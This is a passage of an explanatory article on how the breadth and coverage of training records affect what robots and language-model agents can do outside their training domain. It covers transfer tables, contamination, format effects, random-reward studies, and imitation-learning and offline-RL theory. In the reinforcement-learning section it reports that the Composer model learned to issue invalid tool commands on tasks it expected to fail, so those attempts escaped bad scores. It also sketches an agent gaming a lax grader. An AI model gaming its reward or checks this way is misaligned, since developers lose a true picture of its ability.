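# How the breadth of training data affects what learned systems can do outside their training domain

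## Records of action and the systems trained on them

Robots, game-playing programs and software agents built on language models all act, observe the result, and act again. Most of them now learn from records of earlier attempts, both successful and failed. A system trained this way often does well on cases like those in its records and badly on others. One of the main things researchers vary to try to close this gap is the breadth of the training data, meaning how many different places, objects, tasks, methods or environments the records cover.

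The problem affects robot builders most, because their records are scarce. Developers of language models could start with existing text, which Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No comparable store of physical movement exists. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) gives the example of a mop, since no archive records how hard to press on one. Robot builders need someone to make each record, so they have to choose between recording more in the same settings and recording in new ones.

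### One attempt, step by step

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task: what the system observed, what it did at each step and how the attempt ended. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a recent robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. At each step, the model's observation consists of up to four camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and its action is a command that moves the joints or the gripper. Most of their robots run at 50 steps a second, so a ten-second attempt to put a plate into a dishwasher rack takes 500 steps. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run, which would come to 12,000 steps at the same rate. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that the run included 61 separate acts of walking and handling.

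There also needs to be a rule for when the attempt ends. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a set of real-world robot tests, includes a task of this kind with a countertop dish rack. The task is done when the plate stands upright in a slot, stable and fully supported by the rack, and the robot has let go.

Suppose a robot makes two ten-second attempts. In the first, the gripper closes on the plate's rim, lifts it, tips it upright, lowers it between two prongs and opens. The second goes the same way for eight seconds, but then the plate's edge comes down on top of a prong, the gripper opens anyway, and the plate topples. By the rule above, the first attempt is a success and the second a failure, although the first eight seconds of both are equally good. Such slips are common. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* mentions misgrasps, collisions, and racks that leave only about a centimetre for error.

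Recording only that an attempt failed does not show which step went wrong, so some developers record more detail. *RoboColosseum* scores a table-clearing task by giving one point for each item that reaches the tray. Ai and colleagues label their trajectories with the duration of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the stretches where the robot made a mistake.

A software agent's trajectory has the same structure but different contents. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converts 13 datasets to one format, in which actions and observations alternate. An action is a tool call, a piece of code or a message to the user, and an observation is a web page, a program's output or the user's reply. The trajectories average about ten rounds, though those from one collection of bug-fixing tasks average nearly 27. Such records are now plentiful, and *On the Behavioral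 Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 of them from 21 public benchmarks, each with its task and outcome.

Training on trajectories produces a policy, the learned rule that chooses an action from what the system has observed so far. A rollout is a trajectory that the model being trained produces itself. The policy acts in an environment, which has its own observations, permitted actions and scoring method. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules, which suits a website or a command line well. In robot studies, the word usually means a physical place, such as a kitchen. A domain is a family of tasks that share their subject, setting and rules, such as school mathematics or online shopping.

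### Where the records come from

The oldest source of training data for robots is human demonstration, usually by teleoperation, in which a person works a set of controls and the robot's arms follow. The recordings fit the robot's body exactly, because that body made the movements. Collecting them is slow and expensive, since every hour of data takes a robot and an operator, and Potter adds that only a fraction of the data is useful. The work can also be very monotonous. One operator in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

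Developers have therefore looked for ways to collect data without a robot. The company Sunday gives people a glove that records how they move as they clean and tidy. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that Sunday has collected about 10 million episodes of household routines from more than 500 homes, and Sunday reports a 90% success rate in converting glove recordings into equivalent robot data. Plain video is even cheaper. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes people who earn money by filming their own chores. Video contains no motor commands, so developers have to infer the movements and adapt them to a robot with different proportions and fewer fingers.

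Systems already in use produce logs. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer partly on how real users respond to it. Some firms organize their business around such records. A MarketWatch reporter had an apartment cleaned by a robot that people steered from an office a few miles away. Tau, the firm that provided the service, takes the data into account when it sets its prices.

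A model's own rollouts are another source of training data. Ai and colleagues trained their model on the attempts, including failed ones, that earlier versions had made during testing. Rollouts are easy to collect for software agents, but Song and colleagues note that an existing agent can record only what it is capable of doing, which limits the variety and difficulty of the resulting data.

Simulation supplies attempts at a task without a physical robot or a live user, but it works better for some jobs than for others. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, note that a programmer's computer is much easier to reproduce faithfully than a robot's surroundings, and that the person giving the instructions is the hardest part of their own setting to simulate. Many developers mix data sources. *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, was trained on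 human video, synthetic data and real robot trajectories.

### Three ways to learn from them

The simplest method is imitation. The model predicts the next action from the observations at some point in a trajectory, and training adjusts it towards the recorded action. That is, training raises the average of log π(a | o, c), where π(a | o, c) is the probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action a after observations o and instruction c. Language-model developers call their version supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The formula does not take into account how the attempt ended, so a movement that topples a plate counts as much as one that puts it in place, and a model that copies both will sometimes topple plates. The usual remedy is to discard the failures. For one experiment, *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, selected the 15,748 of 22,309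 trajectories that had passed an automatic check. Ai and colleagues instead keep the failures and use their labels. During training, their model receives the quality score and the mistake mark along with the instruction, and when it is used, it is asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. The researchers warn that without such labels, a model blends good and bad ways of doing a job into something mediocre.

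In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by fresh trial and error. It acts, something scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Failures are part of the method because scores are informative only if some attempts score lower than others. Jackson and colleagues train the language model Composer this way. They release a version, turn users' responses into scores, adjust the model, test the new version for setbacks and release it, as often as every five hours. At first they discarded every attempt in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

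Offline RL also learns from scores, but it uses a fixed set of past attempts and makes no new ones. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an untrained system cannot safely experiment when its environment includes patients or students, but logs of normal operation may already exist. Many offline RL methods split the recorded attempts into single steps and estimate how much reward each action eventually leads to in each situation. They can therefore learn from failed attempts, including their good parts, for example by combining the first eight seconds of the attempt that toppled the plate with a better finish from another. But they cannot test their estimates by making new attempts. If every recorded attempt lowers the plate from the right, a policy that lowers it from the left relies on an estimate with no evidence behind it.

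### Volume, breadth and coverage

More records of plates lowered from the right do not remove that last difficulty. "More data" can mean greater volume, which is the number of records, or greater breadth, which is how much the records vary. Suppose a team can collect 1,600 demonstrations of dishwasher loading. It could record all of them in one kitchen, or 50 in each of 32 kitchens. The volume is the same, but the breadth differs by a factor of 32 if the team counts kitchens. If it counts kinds of plate, people demonstrating or ways of gripping instead, the two sets might differ less, or the one-kitchen set might be broader.

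Coverage is the extent to which the records include the situations a good policy would encounter and the actions it would take in them. Offline RL's guarantees rely on a formal definition of this idea. Unlike volume and breadth, coverage depends on where the robot will work. The 1,600 demonstrations from the first kitchen probably give the better coverage for a robot that will never leave it, including the awkward back corner of the rack, but they give very little for a robot sold to the public. Breadth does not guarantee coverage either. If all 32 households started with an empty dishwasher, no record shows how to fit a plate into a half-full one, and if every demonstration went smoothly, none shows what to do after a slip.

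Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between ways of adding to a software agent's training data. A developer can add more trajectories for the same tasks, new tasks under the same rules, or environments with different rules, where the available commands or their effects differ. They argue that the first two mainly improve the agent under the rules it was trained on, and that only the third prepares it for a change of rules.

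### From a new plate to a new subject

The situations a trained system may meet can lie close to its records or a long way off. Roughly from near to far, they look like this:

| What is new | For a robot that loads dishwashers | For a system built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | A familiar plate at a new angle in a familiar kitchen | A new problem of a familiar type |
| The place or object | A kitchen or a bowl absent from the records | An unfamiliar shop that works like the familiar ones |
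| The task | Wiping the counter | Returning a purchase, after training on placing orders |
| The body or interface | A longer, heavier arm | A command line in place of a web browser |
| The subject | Seldom arises | Questions about law, after training on mathematics |

The order is only approximate, because a change that looks slight to a person can demand quite different behaviour. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by whether they alter the image, the instruction or the movement required. Its example is a robot told to put a carrot on a plate. New lighting alters only the image. A more slippery surface alters the movement, although the camera may show no difference. Swapping the carrot for a zucchini alters all three. A new robot body can be equally demanding. Ai and colleagues tested their model on arms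 that were longer and much heavier than most in its training data and stood at the sides of the table. Those arms need a different strategy for the same job.

Transfer occurs when training changes performance outside the training domain, for better or worse. It is hard to test for properly, and researchers differ on where a domain ends. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) calls its tests in new rooms with new objects "out-of-domain", though the task stayed the same. In work on language models, the same phrase may mean a move from mathematics to law. Later sections therefore group the evidence by what was new in the test, regardless of what the study calls it.

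### More, or more varied?

The amount and variety of training data usually grow together, which makes it hard to tell which one improves performance. A team that visits ten more kitchens, for example, also collects 500 more demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the advantage of diversity over volume as the most consistent finding in robot learning. It also warns that controlled studies remain rare, and calls for experiments that vary the two independently while the training procedure stays fixed. *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of first-person human recordings, includes such a test. The total stays at two hours in a single scene, while the number of people demonstrating rises from one to 16, who supply seven and a half minutes each.

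The split of 1,600 demonstrations into 32 sets of 50 comes from *Data Scaling Laws*, which used simpler tasks such as pouring water and folding towels. With 8 pairs of place and object in training, performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations. With 16 pairs it stopped at about 800, and with 32 at about 1,600. On those tasks, more demonstrations helped up to about 50 per pair, so adding pairs raised the total number that was useful.

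*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) offers more support for volume. When the variety of tasks was maintained, a robot model's average score rose from 0.47 after training on 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 after a million. The two results are compatible, since a model may take a very long time to learn all it can from a sufficiently varied collection. The larger set probably also contained more distinct situations, in which case volume explains only part of the improvement.

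It is less clear how much broad training data helps with new tasks. *Data Scaling Laws* trained a separate policy for each task and did not study generalization to new tasks, which it said would require data from thousands of tasks. Its policies could pour water in rooms they had never been in, but this is not evidence that they could load a dishwasher in any room. Figure reports that the same Helix model that folded towels and sorted packages later loaded dishwashers with no new algorithms, "just new data". The demonstration shows that the model's design carried over to the new task, but not how much of the skill did and how much came from the new data.

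## How transfer is measured and what can be mistaken for it

Researchers test whether training on one domain helps in another by giving the same model tasks that the training left out, once before the training and once after. Several things besides transfer can raise the second score.

### The transfer table

The experimenter picks a base model and records its score on a test from domain B. They train a copy of the model on domain A, then give the copy the same test under the same conditions. The transfer from A to B is the difference:

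transfer(A → B) = score on B after training on A − base model's score on B

With several domains, the experimenter trains a separate copy of the base model on each and tests every copy on all of them. The results fill a table like this one, whose scores are invented:

| | Test: mathematics | Test: law | Test: online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Trained on mathematics | 60 (+20) | 53 (+3) | 18 (−2) |
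| Trained on law | 41 (+1) | 62 (+12) | 21 (+1) |
| Trained on shopping | 40 (0) | 49 (−1) | 45 (+25) |

The large gains on the diagonal are in-domain, because the training and test domains match there. The other cells measure transfer. Training on mathematics raises the law score by 3 points and lowers the shopping score by 2. That drop would be negative transfer if it isn't due to chance. Gains are safest to compare within a column, since the test and the base score stay the same. Comparing them along a row is harder, because 3 points may take more skill on one test than on another.

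Many developers also hold back some tasks from the training domain and test on those. This can show that a model did more than memorize individual tasks, but it doesn't measure transfer to another domain. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) point out that held-out tasks share the training environment's tools, task templates and grader, the program that scores each attempt. Suppose the grader in a simulated shop checks only that an order exists. An agent that always orders the first item on the page would get full marks on both the training and held-out tasks, but would fail in any shop where the grader checks what it bought. Mehta and colleagues held back 40 of their 403 office-work tasks, but used them only to confirm that the training had worked. They looked for transfer on five outside tests, one of which shared some tools with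 the training tasks.

### Learning the answer format

A program that marks mathematics answers usually looks for the result in a set place, such as inside a box. A model that solves the problem but writes the result elsewhere scores zero. Any training that happens to teach the expected layout will therefore raise scores and look as though it improved the model's mathematics.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to false theorems, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then by reinforcement learning (RL). They also tested it on MATH-500, 500 competition problems not used in training. The base model solved 13% of the problems, the SFT model 55% and the RL model 65%. The researchers attributed part of the SFT model's gain to format, because the base model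 had largely failed to follow the answer template.

Zouak and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as a control. The base model already formatted its answers properly on these problems and scored 0.83. SFT left that score at 0.82, while RL raised it to 0.88, so they conclude that the transfer came with RL. That seems reasonable, but GSM8K is also much easier for the model and leaves less room for improvement, so we can't tell from it how many of the 42 points that SFT added on MATH-500 came from format.

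The wording around a question can have a similar effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models did much worse when the question was placed in the official chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. A study that tests the base model with the template therefore starts from too low a score. For one model, much of the apparent gain from RL only restored what it could do without the template. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* for models that have already learned to follow instructions, which lose accuracy without the template. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore be unfair to some of them.

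### Remembering the test

Some test questions and solutions posted online end up in the text used for pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from a vast collection of documents. Researchers call this contamination. Both versions of a model in a before-and-after comparison were pretrained on the same text, but contamination can still distort the result if the later training makes the model better at retrieving that text.

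Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this possibility in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Rewarding the model for matching incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing.

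Shao and colleagues proposed that the RL algorithm itself strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. The algorithm limits, or clips, how far one update can change each token's probability, and the limit allows larger changes for tokens that are already likely. For example, reasoning in program code without running it rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had memorized the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have read. Training with correct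 rewards steadily improved performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

Contamination probably does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping was too weak to explain them, and found that random rewards could also help a model from the Llama family. This model, which had already been trained on a stronger model's answers, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps before the run collapsed. They argue that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But they note that the Llama model's base and teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement does not rule out memorization.

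*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its pretraining. Training with random rewards barely improved the early versions. It raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%, in one later version that had just begun to train on more selective, task-focused data. In another experiment, the training questions were strings of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the usual mathematics instruction preceded the strings, but never passed 23% without it. Training can apparently bring out an ability that a model already has, even when it teaches nothing about the subject. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. The instruction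 also specified the answer format, so some of the gain in the second experiment may be another format effect.

The breadth of the prompts may also matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 everyday chatbot requests. The narrow mathematics set reproduced the gains in mathematics, while the broad chatbot set barely changed the score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. For OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32% but lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following by only 2 or 3 points. Clay and colleagues attribute the contrast to breadth, but their broad sets were also 100 times larger, so the experiment does not separate breadth from volume.

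*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release.

A practical problem for research on transfer is that much of the evidence comes from one family of models. All 21 open reasoning models listed by Hochlehnert and colleagues descend from Qwen2.5, and many transfer studies start from it too. If such a model trains on logic puzzles and then improves on MATH-500, it may have learned something about mathematics from the puzzles, or the training may have made it easier to recall solutions it had already memorized. Using a newer Qwen model may not help, because *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B.

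### Hidden similarity

Test examples can closely resemble the training data even when none of them appeared in it. This became a concern early on with CLIP, an image model trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures. CLIP does unusually well on tests that show the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, in different forms such as sketches. But a collection that large probably includes many sketches, so the results may partly reflect training on similar images.

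*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training set contains close matches to the test pictures. The researchers removed the training pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own pictures are, then trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Near-duplicates therefore explain little of CLIP's success. However, most pictures in each style remained in the training set. A model trained without the sketches closest to the test sketches may still have learned from thousands of others, so the result does not show that it could handle a style it had never seen. Testing that would require removing the whole style from the training set.

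Researchers can run such experiments only if they have the training data. Mehta and colleagues could not inspect their base model's training data, so they did not claim that the outside tests were new to the model. In robotics, it is often hard to call a task unseen, because a task with a new name may consist of movements the robot was already trained on.

### Chance

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes a test. These differences are large on short tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score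 by up to 8 points. When they re-evaluated a set of RL-trained models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, they found no statistically significant improvement over the base model.

Repeating a test on one trained model does not show how much the result depends on the training run. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues that gave an average gain of 26.8 points, four of eight otherwise identical runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four ended, on average, close to where they began. A team that trained only once could have reported a large gain or no effect. The variation is usually smaller, but it can still reverse a ranking. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three runs of one method scored 45.0, 42.1 and 38.3 on AIME 2026, and the highest-scoring run had the lowest score of the three on AIME 2024.

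More tests give stronger evidence of transfer only if they measure different things. Suppose training has no effect and each score is equally likely to rise or fall. The scores on five independent tests would then all rise with probability 1/32, about 3%. If all five tests depend on the same skill, such as writing valid tool commands, their scores tend to rise or fall together, and the probability moves toward one half. Mehta and colleagues saw improvement on all five of their tests outside the training domain, but they did not claim statistical significance because they had trained the model only once and the tests were correlated.

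### What a convincing test needs

A study that compares training domains should use the same amount of data for each, or the domain with the most records may seem to transfer best only because of its size. Equal numbers of records may not be enough, because a successful attempt at one of Mehta and colleagues' office tasks takes 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, far more than a typical school mathematics problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, therefore recommends equal computation. It also recommends that researchers repeat their experiments on a model outside the Qwen family.

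Each cell of the table needs several training runs, with the spread reported alongside the average. In one comparison by Zouak and colleagues, one way of giving rewards beat another in three training runs and lost in the fourth, so they left that comparison out of their main claim. Short tests need repeating too, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations.

At least one test domain should be known to be absent from all earlier training. Problems generated by a program after the model's release nearly meet this condition. Without such problems, researchers can compare results on an older test and a newer one. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model scored 8.7%. The later competition was harder, which may explain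 some of the difference, but a gain that disappears on newer questions may mean that earlier training included the older ones.

Finally, a format-only baseline measures how much a model gains from learning the required format alone. The experimenter trains another copy of the base model and rewards it for using that format, whether or not its answer is right. When Shao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, almost half of the 29.1 points it gained from rewards for correct answers. Random rewards were a stricter baseline in this case because they raised the score by 21.4 points, only 7.7 fewer than rewards for correct answers.

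## Why a system's competence depends on what its records cover

A transfer table shows where a trained system fails, and coverage partly explains why. A system has little information about situations that its records leave out. Theorists have worked out how much coverage matters for imitation, offline reinforcement learning (RL) and language models, mostly when the system is trained and used on the same task.

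### How small errors grow

Imitation learning trains a policy on situations an expert encountered, but once the policy acts on its own, its actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a dishwasher-loading robot learned from smooth demonstrations, and its gripper drifts a centimetre to the left. If no demonstration passed through that position, the next action is partly a guess and may take the gripper further off course, a problem researchers call compounding error.

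Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. Let ε be how often the policy's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then:

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of a mistake and the other from its consequences. Over T steps, the policy has at most a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path. Once it leaves, it may get every remaining step wrong, for a total loss of at most T. With ε = 0.001, the extra loss is at most 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the limit.

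In some tasks, one mistake can lead to many more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. Suppose it errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. By their formula, it will make about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it relies on its own predictions, compared with one if errors did not carry over.

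If any mistake ruins the attempt, for instance by breaking the plate, a policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over the 500 steps of a ten-second attempt, the probability falls to 0.7%. To succeed nine times out of ten over 500 steps, the policy could make only about one mistake per 4,750 steps. Robots do complete attempts of this length, so their errors must be either very rare or, more plausibly, recoverable.

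### Recording the recovery

Demonstrations without mistakes do not show a policy how to recover from one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, then let it act while the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. They add these answers to the earlier records, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat.

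This changes the limit on the extra cost to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures errors in the situations that the policy itself meets. If u is 5 and ε is 0.001, the extra cost is at most about 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200 steps, so the limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The advantage disappears when u is as large as T, which can happen when the expert can't undo a mistake, such as breaking a plate.

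Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 records. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off the track. Both methods could use the same number of records, so the benefit came from the situations the records covered.

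The researchers saw something similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Ordinary imitators often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its records had no examples of getting free of one. DAgger's records included such examples, and Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 long. When the expert also took the controls some of the time during data collection, the average rose to 3,030. The difference is small, but the researchers suggest that the expert freed Mario when he was stuck, making the records more varied.

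DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert available to respond to whatever situations the policy creates. That is expensive with a human and a robot. For software agents, a teacher policy can supply the actions instead, as *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes. Another approach in robotics is to have the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out before observing the scene again. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, this leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound, though the robot reacts more slowly if something moves in the meantime.

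### When longer tasks are no harder

The T² limit describes the worst case, and plain imitation can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly, uses one rule for all steps, and trains as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Under these conditions, the chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path during an attempt depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of rules it could have adopted, but not on T. This removes one factor of T from the bound. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate once they adjusted the scores for length.

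*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that length strongly affects plain imitation and affects DAgger less. It suggests that the two sets of results differ because its learners could not represent the expert's rule exactly. If so, more demonstrations of the same kind will not solve the problem, since even unlimited data would leave some error at each step.

Errors can grow faster when a system imitates physical movement than when it imitates text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions can take any value in a range, as joint angles can, the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert's own movements are stable. With a fixed list of possible actions, such as a language model's tokens, the error grows at most polynomially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection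 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that no change to the learning procedure alone can avoid the exponential growth. It therefore studies committing to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory demonstrations to improve coverage.

### Putting a number on coverage

Offline RL has no expert to ask about situations outside its records. Theorists measure the coverage of such records with the concentrability coefficient, C. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for a target policy, meaning the one whose performance the learner should match:

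C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of the target policy's steps in which it takes action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is the share of recorded steps that contain the same pair. If a good policy for loading a dishwasher spends 10% of its steps easing a plate into a half-full rack, but only 0.5% of the recorded steps show this, the ratio d/μ for that pair is 20, so C is at least 20. If the target policy produced the records, C is 1.

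The coefficient C counts single steps instead of complete attempts. Jiang and Xie imagine a task with one situation and two possible actions, and records made by choosing between them at random. Over 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions turns up about once in a million attempts. But each action makes up half of the records, so C is only 2. Records that contain good single steps are therefore enough for an offline method that combines parts of different attempts.

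Simple offline methods need data that cover every policy they might consider, because a single action whose value they overestimate can end up in the final policy. Such coverage is rarely practical. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy. Jiang and Xie describe a branching tree in which different sequences of actions never lead back to the same place. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and whatever data the developers collect, at least one path will make up less than a millionth of it. Covering one good policy is much easier because it takes only records of the path that policy follows.

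### Pessimism about thin evidence

A learner can make do with coverage of one good policy if it distrusts actions that it has seldom seen. The simplest example is a bandit, a problem with one situation and several actions, which gets its name from slot machines. Suppose a robot can grip a plate in three ways, and its records contain 1,000 tries:

| Grip | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Penalty | Rate minus penalty |
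|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 900 | 630 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Both sides | 98 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Underside | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

A learner that picks the grip with the highest success rate will choose the underside grip because it succeeded in both of its recorded tries. If that grip works 30% of the time, it has a 9% chance of succeeding twice in a row, so the record could plausibly be luck. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each grip's success rate, and so chooses the rim grip.

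The penalties follow a formula that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n), where k is the number of actions, n is the number of times the action appears in the records, and δ is the accepted risk that at least one estimate is off by more than its penalty. With three actions and a 5% risk, the penalty is about 1.55/√n. If the rim grip is the best, the learner's choice can fall short of it by at most twice the rim grip's penalty, or about 0.10. This limit does not depend on the poor evidence about the other two grips.

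Without pessimism, a learner can do worse when its records add a little data about many more actions. Suppose the records include ten further grips with one try each, and each has a 25% chance of success. There is a 94% chance that at least one of them succeeds on its only try and so looks perfect. Pessimism can also lead to mistakes. If the underside grip really worked 95% of the time, a pessimistic learner would still reject it, and could not correct the mistake without new attempts.

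### What happens as C grows

In a bandit, C is 1 divided by the best action's share of the records. The rim grip's penalty falls to 0.05 after about 957 tries, so the whole dataset must contain about 957 × C tries, which is about 1,900 if C is 2, about 19,000 if C is 20, and almost a million if C is 1,000. More generally, the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/N), where N is the total number of records, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that when C can be 2 or more, no method can do much better in the worst case. When C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, and copying the most common action works even better.

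If the target policy does something the records never show, such as lowering a plate from the left, μ is zero for that pair and C is infinite, however many records there are. The learner then has no guarantee of matching that policy, but it can still come close to the best policy the data cover.

Some learners can get around an infinite C by assuming structure. For example, a learner might assume that plate size and the side of the rack affect success separately. If its records show that small plates succeed 90% of the time on the left and 80% on the right, and large plates succeed 70% of the time on the left, it can infer a rate of 60% for large plates on the right without any records of them. Jiang and Xie explain that for learners with linear assumptions like this one, the data need to cover only the relevant features instead of every combination. The inference can be wrong if the assumption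 is wrong. If large plates on the right block the spray arm, for instance, their true success rate could be zero.

Broader records can also make a system worse. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include steps recorded after someone put it on a shelf, where it never goes in normal use. The learning algorithm has no way to filter out these irrelevant steps, and they can distort its estimates elsewhere. Recording complete attempts from a normal starting point avoids this particular problem.

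A system that learns by trial and error can collect the missing records itself if it can find them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can do this efficiently if some possible dataset would cover all the policies under consideration well, even if nobody has that dataset. Some video games meet this condition because their many screen images come from a small number of underlying states. A possible dataset that covers just one good policy is not enough. Such a dataset exists for every task, since it could consist of the good policy's own attempts, but the learner may have no efficient way to discover them.

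### A language model's chance of a good answer

The same difficulty arises when language models learn by RL. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score counts only relative to the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model gets no indication of what to do differently.

How often this happens depends on the model's chance of answering correctly before the training. If p is that chance, a group of 8 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8:

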